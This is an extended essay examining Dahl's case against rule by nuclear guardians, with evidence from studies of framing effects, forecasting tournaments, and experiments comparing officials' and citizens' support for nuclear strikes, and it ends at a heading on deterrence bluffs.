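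A defender of guardianship could propose replacing the present officials with better ones who have moral as well as technical training. Dahl asks who would choose the first guardians, and whether they would pick their own successors. If they did, a government of talented people could easily become a government of well-connected families. There would also have to be a way to dismiss bad guardians. In the lecture, Dahl says that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify, recruit and train guardians, or to remove them. This does not prove that no such way exists, since courts and universities select people fairly well. But they mostly select for skills that colleagues can examine, and they work under laws they do not control.

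### Instrumental knowledge

Dahl accepted that weapons specialists know a great deal that other citizens do not, but he objected that this knowledge is a poor qualification for ruling, partly because it is narrow. Anyone who specializes in one subject has to neglect others, so a designer of guidance systems may know very little about Soviet politics.

There is also no single science that combines the moral and technical understanding needed for good policy, although Plato imagined one. Dahl proposes a test for any philosophers, social scientists or physicists who say their own discipline comes close. They should explain what policies they would adopt in a dozen areas, specialists in each area should examine the answers, and the rest of the public should judge how well they did.

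His third objection is that experts often depend on assumptions about how the world works that are not strictly technical or even very rigorous. One example is Murphy's law, that if things can go wrong they probably will. This is not a scientific law, but a lot of experience supports it. A planner who expects a complicated system to work as designed makes the opposite assumption, which is no more scientific. Dahl also cites the mathematician John Kemeny, who led the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Kemeny met distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on the religious, and who confidently asserted things they knew were only small possibilities.

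Dahl's main evidence from nuclear policy is the American decision to put several separately aimed warheads, called "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles" (MIRVs), on one missile. This gave each missile more destructive power, but the Soviet Union did the same and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to smaller missiles with one warhead each, which would be easier to verify. Many critics had predicted the trouble when the decision was made, from common sense and a general view of how rivals behave.

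The other two examples are about equipment and procedure. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for incoming missiles, had no reliable emergency power supply. The problem had somehow been overlooked.

There was also the "Football", the locked briefcase with the coded messages that a president would use to order a nuclear launch. Bill Gulley, who was responsible for it from the Johnson administration to the Carter administration, later wrote that no new president in his time had more than one briefing on its contents, always before the inauguration and among dozens of others. The contents changed constantly, but as far as Gulley knew, no president ever received an update. No president could open the case either. Only some junior officers, the military aides, and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination. If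 the man carrying the case had a heart attack on the way to the president, someone would have to blow it open.

A defender of guardianship can fairly object that Dahl chose these failures selectively. The missing power supply was a maintenance problem that a more democratic process would probably not have found. The briefcase also fits his argument poorly, because the person who knew too little was the elected president. Dahl could reply that this is what should worry people, since the president had the legal authority but his subordinates had the combination.

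MIRV is better evidence, because it was a real policy choice and outsiders foresaw the result. Still, one case cannot show how often outsiders do better than insiders. Dahl found some broader support in a 1980 article by J. Scott Armstrong, who reviewed studies of forecasting in many fields and found none that showed an important advantage for experts. Researchers have since studied that question much more carefully. From this evidence Dahl draws the fairly modest conclusion that technocrats should work under a government run by other people. He compares it to Georges Clemenceau's remark that war is too important to leave to the generals.

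### Choices that have no expert answer

Dahl thought that recent research on decision-making had exposed a flaw in guardianship that older philosophers could not have seen. Most major policies are gambles, and it isn't obvious that anyone can be an expert in which gambles to take. Defenders of guardianship, however, often assume that the rulers' knowledge would come close to certainty.

His first example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would kill 600 people, and that the government could adopt one of two programmes. The researchers could describe the same two programmes by how many people would be saved or by how many would die.

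| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |

The gamble has the same expected result as the certain option. On average, (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200 people live and (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 600) = 400 die. The two wordings also describe the same outcomes, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die.

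When Tversky and Kahneman described the programmes in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent of 152 respondents chose the certain option over the gamble. When the outcomes are described as deaths, most people prefer the gamble. The usual explanation is that a loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a teaching text, compares finding 20 euros in the street with losing 20 euros. On this account, people want to secure the 200 lives when these look like a gain, but will take a chance to avoid 400 deaths.

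Either choice is reasonable on its own, but preferring the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other is inconsistent, because only the words have changed. Professional knowledge does not seem to prevent this inconsistency. In *Psychology of Preferences*, the two psychologists describe putting the problem to a large number of physicians, and Dahl quotes their finding that sophisticated respondents change their minds as often as naive ones.

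Specialists making real policy would have months to study the problem, unlike people answering a survey question, and might well notice that the two descriptions are equivalent. They would still have to choose between saving 200 people for certain and gambling on saving all 600, and no fact about epidemics would settle which to prefer. The experiment weakens the claim that experts have an advantage, but it gives no reason to trust the public's choice more.

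Dahl then gives a nuclear version. One strategy has a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill almost everyone in the United States. Under the alternative, war is much more likely but would kill only about a quarter of the population.

Dahl does not attach probabilities to these strategies, but suppose the safer-looking one carries a 10 per cent chance of total war and the alternative carries a 40 per cent chance of the milder war. Expected deaths are then 10 per cent of the population in both cases, since 0.10 × 100 and 0.40 × 25 both equal 10. One person might choose to risk total war because there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies, compared with 60 per cent under the alternative. Another might prefer to risk the milder war because the country would survive it. If the chance of the milder war were only 30 per cent, its expected deaths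 would fall to 7.5 per cent, but someone could still reasonably prefer the other strategy for its better chance of peace.

In reality the specialists would also have to guess the probabilities, and could do so only within a very vague range. They could reasonably give their best estimates and let the public choose between the gambles, which would be a form of delegation, and Dahl accepts delegation. But such vague odds would leave a specialist who already favours one strategy plenty of room to favour it again when estimating them.

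### Whether knowledge gives a right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them, but he denies that this gives those people authority over anyone else. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor, as in Dahl's example, needs the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

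Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. These include many mistaken views, but not those of people who are, for example, crazy or vicious. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he uses religion to explain why. If being right were enough, the truth of Catholicism would entitle Catholics to rule everyone else. By the same reasoning, a group of strategists might be right about when to use nuclear weapons first, but other citizens could reasonably doubt it, and the strategists could not settle the matter by insisting that they knew.

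This strengthens Dahl's case because it would apply even to guardians who had all the knowledge he thinks they lack. It is also controversial. Caplan replied on Cato Unbound that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". Estlund himself sees the appeal of this view, since if some people know what a society ought to do, that looks like a strong reason to give them the power to do it.

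Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks the jury was wrong should not let the prisoner go, because the trial is a procedure that reasonable people can accept and that tends to reach the right verdict more often than chance would. Estlund thinks democratic decisions have authority for similar reasons, even when some of them are mistaken. His defense of democracy doesn't rest on how many people support a decision. He doesn't think fairness is enough either, since a government could make decisions fairly by flipping a coin.

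Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's standard would rule out democracy too, along with every other plausible form of government. *Estlund on Epistocracy* objects more narrowly that Estlund has not blocked every version of rule by the informed. These are real problems for his theory, but they do less to support guardianship, because if no form of government can satisfy every reasonable person, government by nuclear experts can't either. *Authority and Expertise* reaches much the same conclusion differently, arguing that citizens of a diverse society have good reason to follow different experts, or none, so no expert can have general authority over all of them.

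Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, defends rule by the informed without relying on the idea that experts should be bosses. He asks readers to imagine three juries. One ignores the evidence, one decides on the basis of wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that none of them has authority over the defendant, even if it happens to reach the correct verdict. He generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, through decisions made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way.

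Brennan also applies the principle to voters, who choose the officials who command the state's power. One way to enforce it would be to require people to pass an exam before voting. He claims that incompetence disqualifies people from power, not that expertise entitles them to it, so he avoids Estlund's fallacy.

Estlund objects that reasonable people would disagree about where to draw the line between competent and incompetent voters. The people who passed might also share some hidden bias that did more harm than their knowledge did good. Brennan accepts much of this. He concludes only that restricted voting would be less unjust than universal voting and would probably have better results, though nobody knows for sure.

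The jury argument is clearly strong in the case of nuclear weapons, since few decisions matter more and the people affected cannot opt out. But it does not lead to guardianship, because Brennan would keep elections and the remaining voters could still remove their leaders. His principle also applies to officials, including generally competent ones who make a particular decision badly. It would count against a president who had heard about the launch options only once, before taking office, and against a planning staff that had never considered how a war might end.

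### Virtue

Dahl worries about what happens to ordinary people, or even rather good ones, when nobody can remove them from power. He does not accuse the officials who run nuclear policy of being unusually selfish. He cites Lord Acton's 1887 remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. He expects that within a few years or a few generations, guardians would start to favour their relatives, enrich themselves and use the state's force to silence critics.

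John Stuart Mill gives a different reason, which would apply even to guardians who remained honest. He thought people's rights and interests are secure only if those people are able and willing to stand up for them. In 1861, when British workers could not vote, he asked whether members of Parliament ever looked at any question, even for an instant, "with the eyes of a workingman", though he did not accuse them of deliberately sacrificing workers. Guardians could likewise overlook people without meaning them harm. The French authorities hid the contamination from their nuclear tests, and whether or not they meant well, the Polynesians who lived near the test sites had little power to make them consider it.

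Officials' good behaviour in a democracy is weak evidence of how they would behave as true guardians, with no outside control and perhaps no respect for public opinion. Supporters of guardianship can point out that judges and central bankers often serve for many years without becoming tyrants, and that few nuclear planners seem to have grown rich from their work. But these people work under laws that others can change, and usually under some outside scrutiny. Dahl adds that American nuclear officials had grown up in a culture that valued democracy.

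Dahl takes his evidence from the authoritarian governments of the twentieth century, many of which described themselves as the only true guardians of the common good. He thinks they confirmed Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. They were also prone to terrible blunders, partly because subordinates distorted the information they gave their superiors and partly because nobody could restrain a leader's eccentricities.

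This evidence is somewhat indirect. A supporter of guardianship could say that these governments never seriously tried to find wise and virtuous rulers, and that a small nuclear authority inside a democracy would be very different from them. Dahl himself mentions the Republic of Venice as an apparent exception, although he thinks the conditions that made it possible have disappeared. He also admits that the sayings of Acton and Mill are practical judgments about how the world tends to work, no more scientific than Murphy's law. They show that relying on guardians' virtue would be imprudent, which is all he needs to show if the burden of proof is on the person asking for permanent power.

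### The worst case and moral learning

Dahl finishes by comparing the two systems at their worst and at their best. He writes that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people, but an imperfect authoritarian government is an abomination, so someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome should choose democracy. He thinks someone who hopes for the best outcome should choose it too, because even under ideal guardians, only the guardians would have the freedom to help make the laws they live under. In an ideal democracy, everyone would have that freedom.

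The comparison of worst cases is less convincing for nuclear weapons than for government in general, because the worst outcome, an all-out nuclear war, could happen under either system. Dahl points out that leaders of non-democratic governments made the worst blunders of the twentieth century, but a democracy dropped the only two nuclear weapons used in war. A defender of guardianship might also propose guardians for nuclear weapons alone and elections for everything else, which would avoid most of the horrors of dictatorship. This division seems unlikely to last, though, because people with irrevocable control over a country's nuclear weapons could put an end to all its other policies within hours, and voters would have no lawful way to stop them.

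Dahl's last argument is about how taking part in government benefits people. Many people object to paternalism in private life because adults who never make their own decisions do not develop their capacity for moral judgment. Dahl thinks the same is true of a whole people. Citizens will sometimes make mistakes, but they can learn from them. In his view, only democracy offers the hope that everyone, and not just a few, will learn to act as morally responsible human beings.

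Most nuclear decisions are not decisions about whether to launch. Citizens can argue for years about which weapons to build or whether to threaten first use, and change their minds before anyone is killed. Nobody would want a country to learn about nuclear war by trial and error, but guardians would have no safer way to learn about it than anyone else.

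## Whether experts judge these risks better than citizens

Dahl's argument rests partly on the factual claim that specialists have little advantage over other people on the questions that matter most in nuclear policy. His broadest evidence for this in 1985 was Armstrong's review of forecasting studies. Researchers have since compared officials, specialists and ordinary citizens much more directly, and some of their findings count against Dahl's claim.

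Judging a risk better can mean three things. People may know more facts, such as how many warheads a country has. They may be better at predicting what will happen. Or they may be better at deciding how many deaths a policy can justify, and whose. The first two are instrumental knowledge, and the third is moral knowledge.

Dahl accepted from the start that specialists know the facts better. His argument for democratic control would be far weaker if they also predicted events much better than anyone else could, or if they weighed lives better because of something other citizens could not acquire.

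### Who knows more

Specialists clearly know more. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that most of the public knows little about these weapons and seldom thinks about them. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf similarly argue that people judge arms control treaties by simple rules of thumb, so experts and politicians can easily shift public opinion.

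This makes polls on the subject harder to interpret, since they may partly measure what politicians have been saying lately. But people don't follow every cue. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some members of the Russian elite called for nuclear strikes. A survey experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* found no significant change in how many Russians approved of using nuclear weapons against NATO.

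Citizens can also seem unscrupulous about nuclear weapons because they don't know the weapons' effects. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a campaign group's summary of two survey experiments, reports that Americans became less willing to use the weapons when they learned what the weapons do to people. Some of the difference between officials and citizens may therefore come from a lack of information that a government could publish.

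### Who predicts better

In the best-known study of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events, collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from the 1980s to 2003. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, predicted events more accurately than the experts. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, though they beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing.

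Tetlock's results suit Dahl fairly well. Some knowledge helped, but beyond the level of a serious newspaper reader, more of it added little.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. From June to October they worked through four stages of forecasting and argument. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

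The typical expert thought human extinction from AI, and from nuclear war, seven or eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives the median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. For nuclear war, the medians were about 0.55 and 0.07 per cent. Months of structured debate barely brought the two groups closer.

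The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by the middle of 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

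| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on the AI questions, but they were further off than the superforecasters on the climate questions. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts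 expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also tested a sample of educated members of the public, who did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. In a normal distribution, that is about the 3rd percentile. The experts' advantage over the public counts somewhat against Dahl, because Armstrong's review had not found an advantage of this kind.

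But it doesn't help the case for guardians much. Individual participants, including experts, did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, so a large group did better than a typical member of it. Superforecasters matched the specialists because they were good at forecasting, though they weren't specialists in each subject.

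A defender of guardianship could answer that superforecasters are the rulers to look for. Dahl said nobody had a reliable way to identify guardians, and a forecasting record is at least an objective test of one ability they would need. But the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on the risks by 2100. The better short-range forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so their record gives little help in choosing between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

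The experts' better record on AI benchmarks may make their higher estimate of the danger slightly more credible, but predicting a test score is very different from predicting whether AI will kill everyone. More forecasts can be checked in 2030. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 specialists to make regular forecasts about AI, which should eventually provide a longer record.

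Forecasters of nuclear war have even less evidence to learn from. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought an all-out nuclear war, so a strategist could be wrong about escalation for an entire career without finding out. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out every day whether the previous day's forecast was right.

### How citizens weigh lives

Researchers have no similar way to score a judgment about whose lives to risk, even after the event, but they can present people with an imaginary war and see what they choose.

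In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory that was working on a nuclear bomb. They found only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Support depended mainly on whether a nuclear weapon would work better than a conventional one, which suggests that respondents did not consider nuclear use unthinkable.

In July 2015 two of the three tried a harder case, which Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, modelled on Truman's decision in 1945. A representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacked a US warship and Congress declared war. The president could order a march on Tehran that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. Different respondents read about different bombings:

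- A conventional attack would kill 100,000 civilians. 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion.
- A nuclear attack would kill 100,000 civilians. 56 per cent preferred it.
- A nuclear attack would kill 2 million civilians. According to War on the Rocks, respondents thought this option worse than the invasion.

The study became famous for another figure, which Sagan gave in Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). He said 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 soldiers. This figure measures support for a president who had already chosen the strike, and it includes some people who would not have chosen it themselves. The public's willingness to go along may be the more worrying result for anyone hoping that voters will restrain a president.

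Most supporters of the nuclear strike said the Iranian people bore some responsibility for the original attack because they had not overthrown their government. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to seriously constrain a president in a war. Support for the actual bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had fallen from 85 per cent in August 1945 to 46 per cent in 2015, but Sagan and Valentino suspected that the later polls were misleading because they did not make respondents choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians.

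Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) thought this forced choice was the problem. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, they repeated a key part of the survey but asked some respondents an open question about what they would do. Most of those people rejected both options and wanted to negotiate, withdraw or attack military targets from the air, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*. More than 80 per cent of respondents agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. People were also much less likely to approve the strike if the researchers had first asked them to think about law or ethics.

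The effect also worked in reverse. In a related paper, Carpenter and Montgomery found that people who had just considered the bombing scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal.

This is a good defence of the public's principles, but it makes the public look rather suggestible. The forced choice is also less artificial than it seems, because while a president can always look for a third option, voters will probably hear about a crisis from officials who have already narrowed the options to two.

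A larger experiment, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), tested how much the answers depend on the expected death tolls. In autumn 2024, the researchers gave a version of the Iran story to 2,957 Americans on an online survey platform. They had requested equal numbers of men and women and of Republicans and Democrats. Each respondent chose between the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians, depending on the version. The expected American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention American deaths.

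Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8 per cent when the story did not mention American deaths to 50 per cent when it mentioned 40,000. For the larger strike it rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. Until American losses reached 8,000, respondents hardly distinguished between killing 100,000 civilians and killing 2 million. Even so, respondents chose the ground war about 70 per cent of the time. Support was lower than in 2015, but the samples and stories differed, so the drop does not show that Americans changed their minds.

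The researchers then offered everyone all three options. Among people who had first seen only the 2-million strike, support for some kind of nuclear attack rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". This increase is not irrational in itself, because a person can consistently prefer the smaller strike to the ground war and the ground war to the larger strike. But among people who had first seen the 100,000 strike, only 32.2 per cent chose a nuclear attack when given the same three options. The difference of almost eight points seems to come from what each group had seen earlier.

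This finding should worry supporters of guardianship as much as supporters of democratic control. A president in a crisis would choose from a list prepared by advisers, and the researchers warn that advisers could manipulate the choice, perhaps unintentionally. The researchers did not test officials, but the physicians in Tversky and Kahneman's study were no better than other people at resisting the effects of wording.

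People's answers also depended on attitudes that had little to do with nuclear weapons. The researchers counted how many of eight punitive views each respondent held, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held five or more were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who held none or one. The smaller strike had the support of 43.5 per cent of Republicans and 20.6 per cent of Democrats, but among the most punitive respondents the two parties were almost equally likely to support it. Punitive views do not fully explain the party difference, since some of the eight, such as those on guns and the southern border, are close to party positions.

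Women were more willing than men to use nuclear weapons in every version of the story that gave a number of American deaths and said the strike would prevent all of them. They were less willing than men when the story didn't mention American deaths. The researchers suggest that women cared more about protecting the troops. If so, men and women knew the same facts but weighed the same lives differently, and a specialist in nuclear strategy would have no special authority to say which of them was right.

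Americans are not unusual in tolerating nuclear use. In experiments in the United States and India, described on Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear strikes even when a foreign country carried them out. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, which probably made the strikes look safer.

### How officials weigh lives

Officials seem less willing than the public to use nuclear weapons, which makes Dahl's claim about moral judgment harder to defend. Logan ran parallel experiments with the American public, before and after the war in Ukraine began, and with a group of US military officers and strategists, who were significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use. In *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf likewise report substantial gaps between British parliamentarians and citizens.

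War games provide similar evidence. In *Would US Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified records of games played by American policymakers and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. War games put people under more pressure than questionnaires do, although players still know that their decisions will not kill anyone.

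The insiders more often refused to destroy a city in a country without nuclear weapons, and most people, on calm reflection, would call that the better moral judgment. This is the best evidence against Dahl so far. A defender of guardianship could reasonably argue that in an angry country, a small professional circle might prevent a massacre.

However, Logan also found that citizens who knew a lot about nuclear weapons, or thought them an important issue, answered more like the officers and strategists. The insiders' restraint may therefore come from having learned about the subject and taken it seriously, which other people can do too, rather than from unusual moral character. Logan's comparison can't prove this, because people who choose to learn about nuclear weapons may have been more cautious to begin with. The experiments on information about nuclear harm support the same explanation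 and avoid this problem, because the researchers supplied the information themselves. Whether citizens would judge better after weeks of organised study and discussion is a separate question.

An officer might also oppose a strike for reasons other than concern for the victims, for example because it would set a dangerous precedent or damage an alliance. Those are good reasons, but they come from instrumental knowledge and don't show that the officer weighs foreign lives more heavily than a voter does.

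The political scientist Joshua Kertzer provides broader evidence that elites are not a different kind of decision-maker. He gathered experiments in which researchers gave political elites and ordinary citizens the same scenarios, changed some detail, and measured how much the answers moved. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022), which re-examined the work, reports that Kertzer found a significant difference between how much elites' and citizens' answers moved in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 11.7 per cent.

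Kertzer also found that elites and citizens held similar views on foreign policy once he allowed for demographic differences. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many gaps in attitudes to "basic compositional differences" between the groups. Much of what looks like expert judgment may therefore reflect who gets into these jobs, which fits Dahl's argument.

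Elite samples are usually small, so a study can easily miss a real difference between elites and citizens. One comparison of German attitudes, *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, surveyed 2,020 citizens but only 101 members of the Bundestag. Kertzer's 162 comparisons also don't contradict Logan, because officers and citizens could both become ten points more willing to strike when American losses rise while officers remained far less willing than citizens. Nuclear weapons may also be an exception to the general pattern, because most citizens have thought so little about them.

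Military training alone does not seem to produce the caution that Logan found. In July 2024 Carpenter's research group asked Americans with military training whether they would obey an order to launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About half said they would, while over a third said they would refuse (Carpenter 2025, *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran*). Most of the remainder said they would disobey, demand answers, desert or resign. When the group repeated the question in June 2025, the share who said they would obey had fallen by five percentage points. Most Americans in the 2024 survey opposed such a strike.

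Dahl's guardians would also need virtue, and the evidence against elites is more direct on this point. In five experiments by the political scientist Curtis Bram, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party in power when given the chance. Nuclear planners do not run for office, so they might behave better, but the experiments give no reason to expect people with power to be less partisan than the people who elected them.

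Officials' restraint may depend partly on public opinion. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, gave British parliamentarians and British and American government employees realistic crisis scenarios and varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike. High public support made these officials noticeably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It had less effect on their willingness to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Learning that the public would approve can thus make officials who are more cautious than the public less so, and public opposition can help to restrain them. Guardians whom nobody could remove would have less reason to heed public opinion.

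## Whether nuclear weapons can be democratically controlled at all

Several writers argue that nuclear weapons work so quickly, and need so few people to fire them, that no public could control them, however well informed. They therefore reject an assumption behind comparing the judgment of experts and citizens, which is that citizens could take charge of these weapons if they were fit to do so. If they are right, a country has to choose between nuclear weapons and full democracy. Dahl hoped that new institutions could recover some of the control citizens had lost.

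### Why the weapon itself may be undemocratic

Many constitutions let a leader act alone in an emergency, on the understanding that the emergency will pass. In 1986 Richard Falk, an American scholar of international law, pointed out that a nuclear war could begin on any day. Van Buuren builds on Falk's point, arguing that a leader who needs exceptional powers to answer a nuclear attack needs them all the time.

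The political scientist Daniel Deudney describes control of nuclear weapons as nuclear despotism because decisions about their use have to be fast, one individual makes them, and the people whose lives are at stake have nobody to represent them at that moment (quoted in Doyle 2013, *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*). He adds that this individual can be mistaken or corrupt, which makes nuclear use more likely.

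Despotism is a strong word for countries that still hold free elections, and Deudney admits that their leaders "remain subject to powerful electoral, judicial, and legislative restraints". Unlike the world wars, deterrence has not so far required governments to organise a whole society for war. Doyle is less reassured and points to the growth of surveillance in nuclear-armed democracies, although fear of terrorism in general drove much of that growth.

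Harvard professor Elaine Scarry doubts that a country can be a monarchy for nuclear war and a democracy for everything else. In *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, a Harvard Magazine article about her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, she argues that the US Constitution put two checks on war: Congress had to declare it, and citizens had to be willing to fight it. As examples of the second, she cites the 250,000 desertions that helped defeat the South in the Civil War and Winston Churchill's complaint that soldiers would not let him intervene against the Reds in Russia.

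A nuclear missile needs no army, so citizens cannot stop it by refusing to serve. Scarry calls it an "out-of-ratio" weapon because it lets very few people kill very many. The magazine lists nine occasions on which four presidents, from Eisenhower to Nixon, considered using nuclear weapons or came close to a nuclear war. According to Scarry, the public knew about only one of them at the time, the Cuban missile crisis, and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later.

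She also blames the bomb for the decline of Congress, which has not formally declared war since 1945. This claim is harder to accept, because presidents had sent troops into combat without a declaration long before then, and the wars in Korea and Vietnam needed so many soldiers and so much money that Congress could have used its powers. Her argument about citizens is stronger, because it depends on how the weapon works and would apply even to a country with a very assertive legislature.

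### The argument for a single decider

A 2013 Defense Department report, quoted in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, a legal commentary, gives the US president "sole authority to order the employment of U.S. nuclear forces". The department used similar language in 2024. The usual argument for this arrangement has three steps:

1. A country must be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because nothing else will reliably deter one.
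2. It must be able to retaliate within minutes, before the attack destroys its weapons or kills its leaders.
3. Only one person can make a decision that quickly.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and shorter-range missiles take less. Radar needs some of that time to detect them. No legislature could meet in the time left, so one person has to hold the power to order a launch before any attack begins. Van Buuren finds that each step of this argument holds only under certain assumptions.

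Retaliation cannot stop missiles already in flight. Its only direct military use is to destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired, which helps only if there is still a country to protect. British officials estimated in 1954 that ten 10-megaton hydrogen bombs could effectively destroy the United Kingdom, and about 15 would do the same to France. A larger country might survive the first attack and have some reason to strike back, but only if it could find and destroy enough of the enemy's remaining missiles.

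Retaliation is therefore valuable mostly as a threat, and a threat works if the enemy believes it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that uncertain threats can deter too. An enemy who sees even a one-in-five chance of losing several large cities has a very good reason not to attack. Some strategists go further and hold that merely having an arsenal is enough, a view known as existential deterrence. If they are right, a country does not have to guarantee retaliation. But nobody can prove this, because it depends on what foreign leaders think, and a government that guesses wrong could lose the whole country. Van Buuren argues that this uncertainty pushes governments towards the most demanding version of deterrence, whether or not they need it.

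The need for speed is also doubtful. All the nuclear-armed democracies are thought to have weapons that would survive a first strike, mainly on submarines or mobile launchers that an enemy cannot reliably find. These could be launched days, weeks or even months later. India has chosen to rely on delayed retaliation, which would give it time to reassemble a government before deciding how to respond.

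Delayed retaliation is possible but less certain than immediate retaliation, and a nervous government will probably prefer the faster kind. Leaders are easier to find than submarines, and a single warhead on the capital could kill the president and most of the people who might take over. A country that waited might have no working government by the time it needed one, and an enemy it had not yet hit could invade. Scarry notes that a deeply submerged American submarine could receive messages at a rate of only about three letters in fifteen minutes.

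A government can avoid the third step by giving orders in advance. British submarines carry "letters of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. France seems to have arranged for its launch authority to pass in wartime to an unelected official called the *inconnu de province*, or "anonymous provincial". Eisenhower authorised some commanders to launch if nobody could reach him.

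These arrangements relieve the time pressure by handing the decision to unelected people. Van Buuren sees a paradox in how the wish for democratic authority helps produce the nuclear monarchy. Supporters of democratic control want an elected civilian to authorise any launch, but that civilian may be dead within the hour and so has to decide quickly and alone.

Even if all three steps held, the argument from speed would justify sole authority only over retaliation. The president's authority also covers first use, which the argument barely supports. A president considering first use is not facing incoming missiles and may have days to decide. Full public debate might provoke the enemy to strike first, but the president could still consult a small group of legislators or judges. The risk of provoking a strike would mostly disappear if the target had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector.

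### The deterrence bluff

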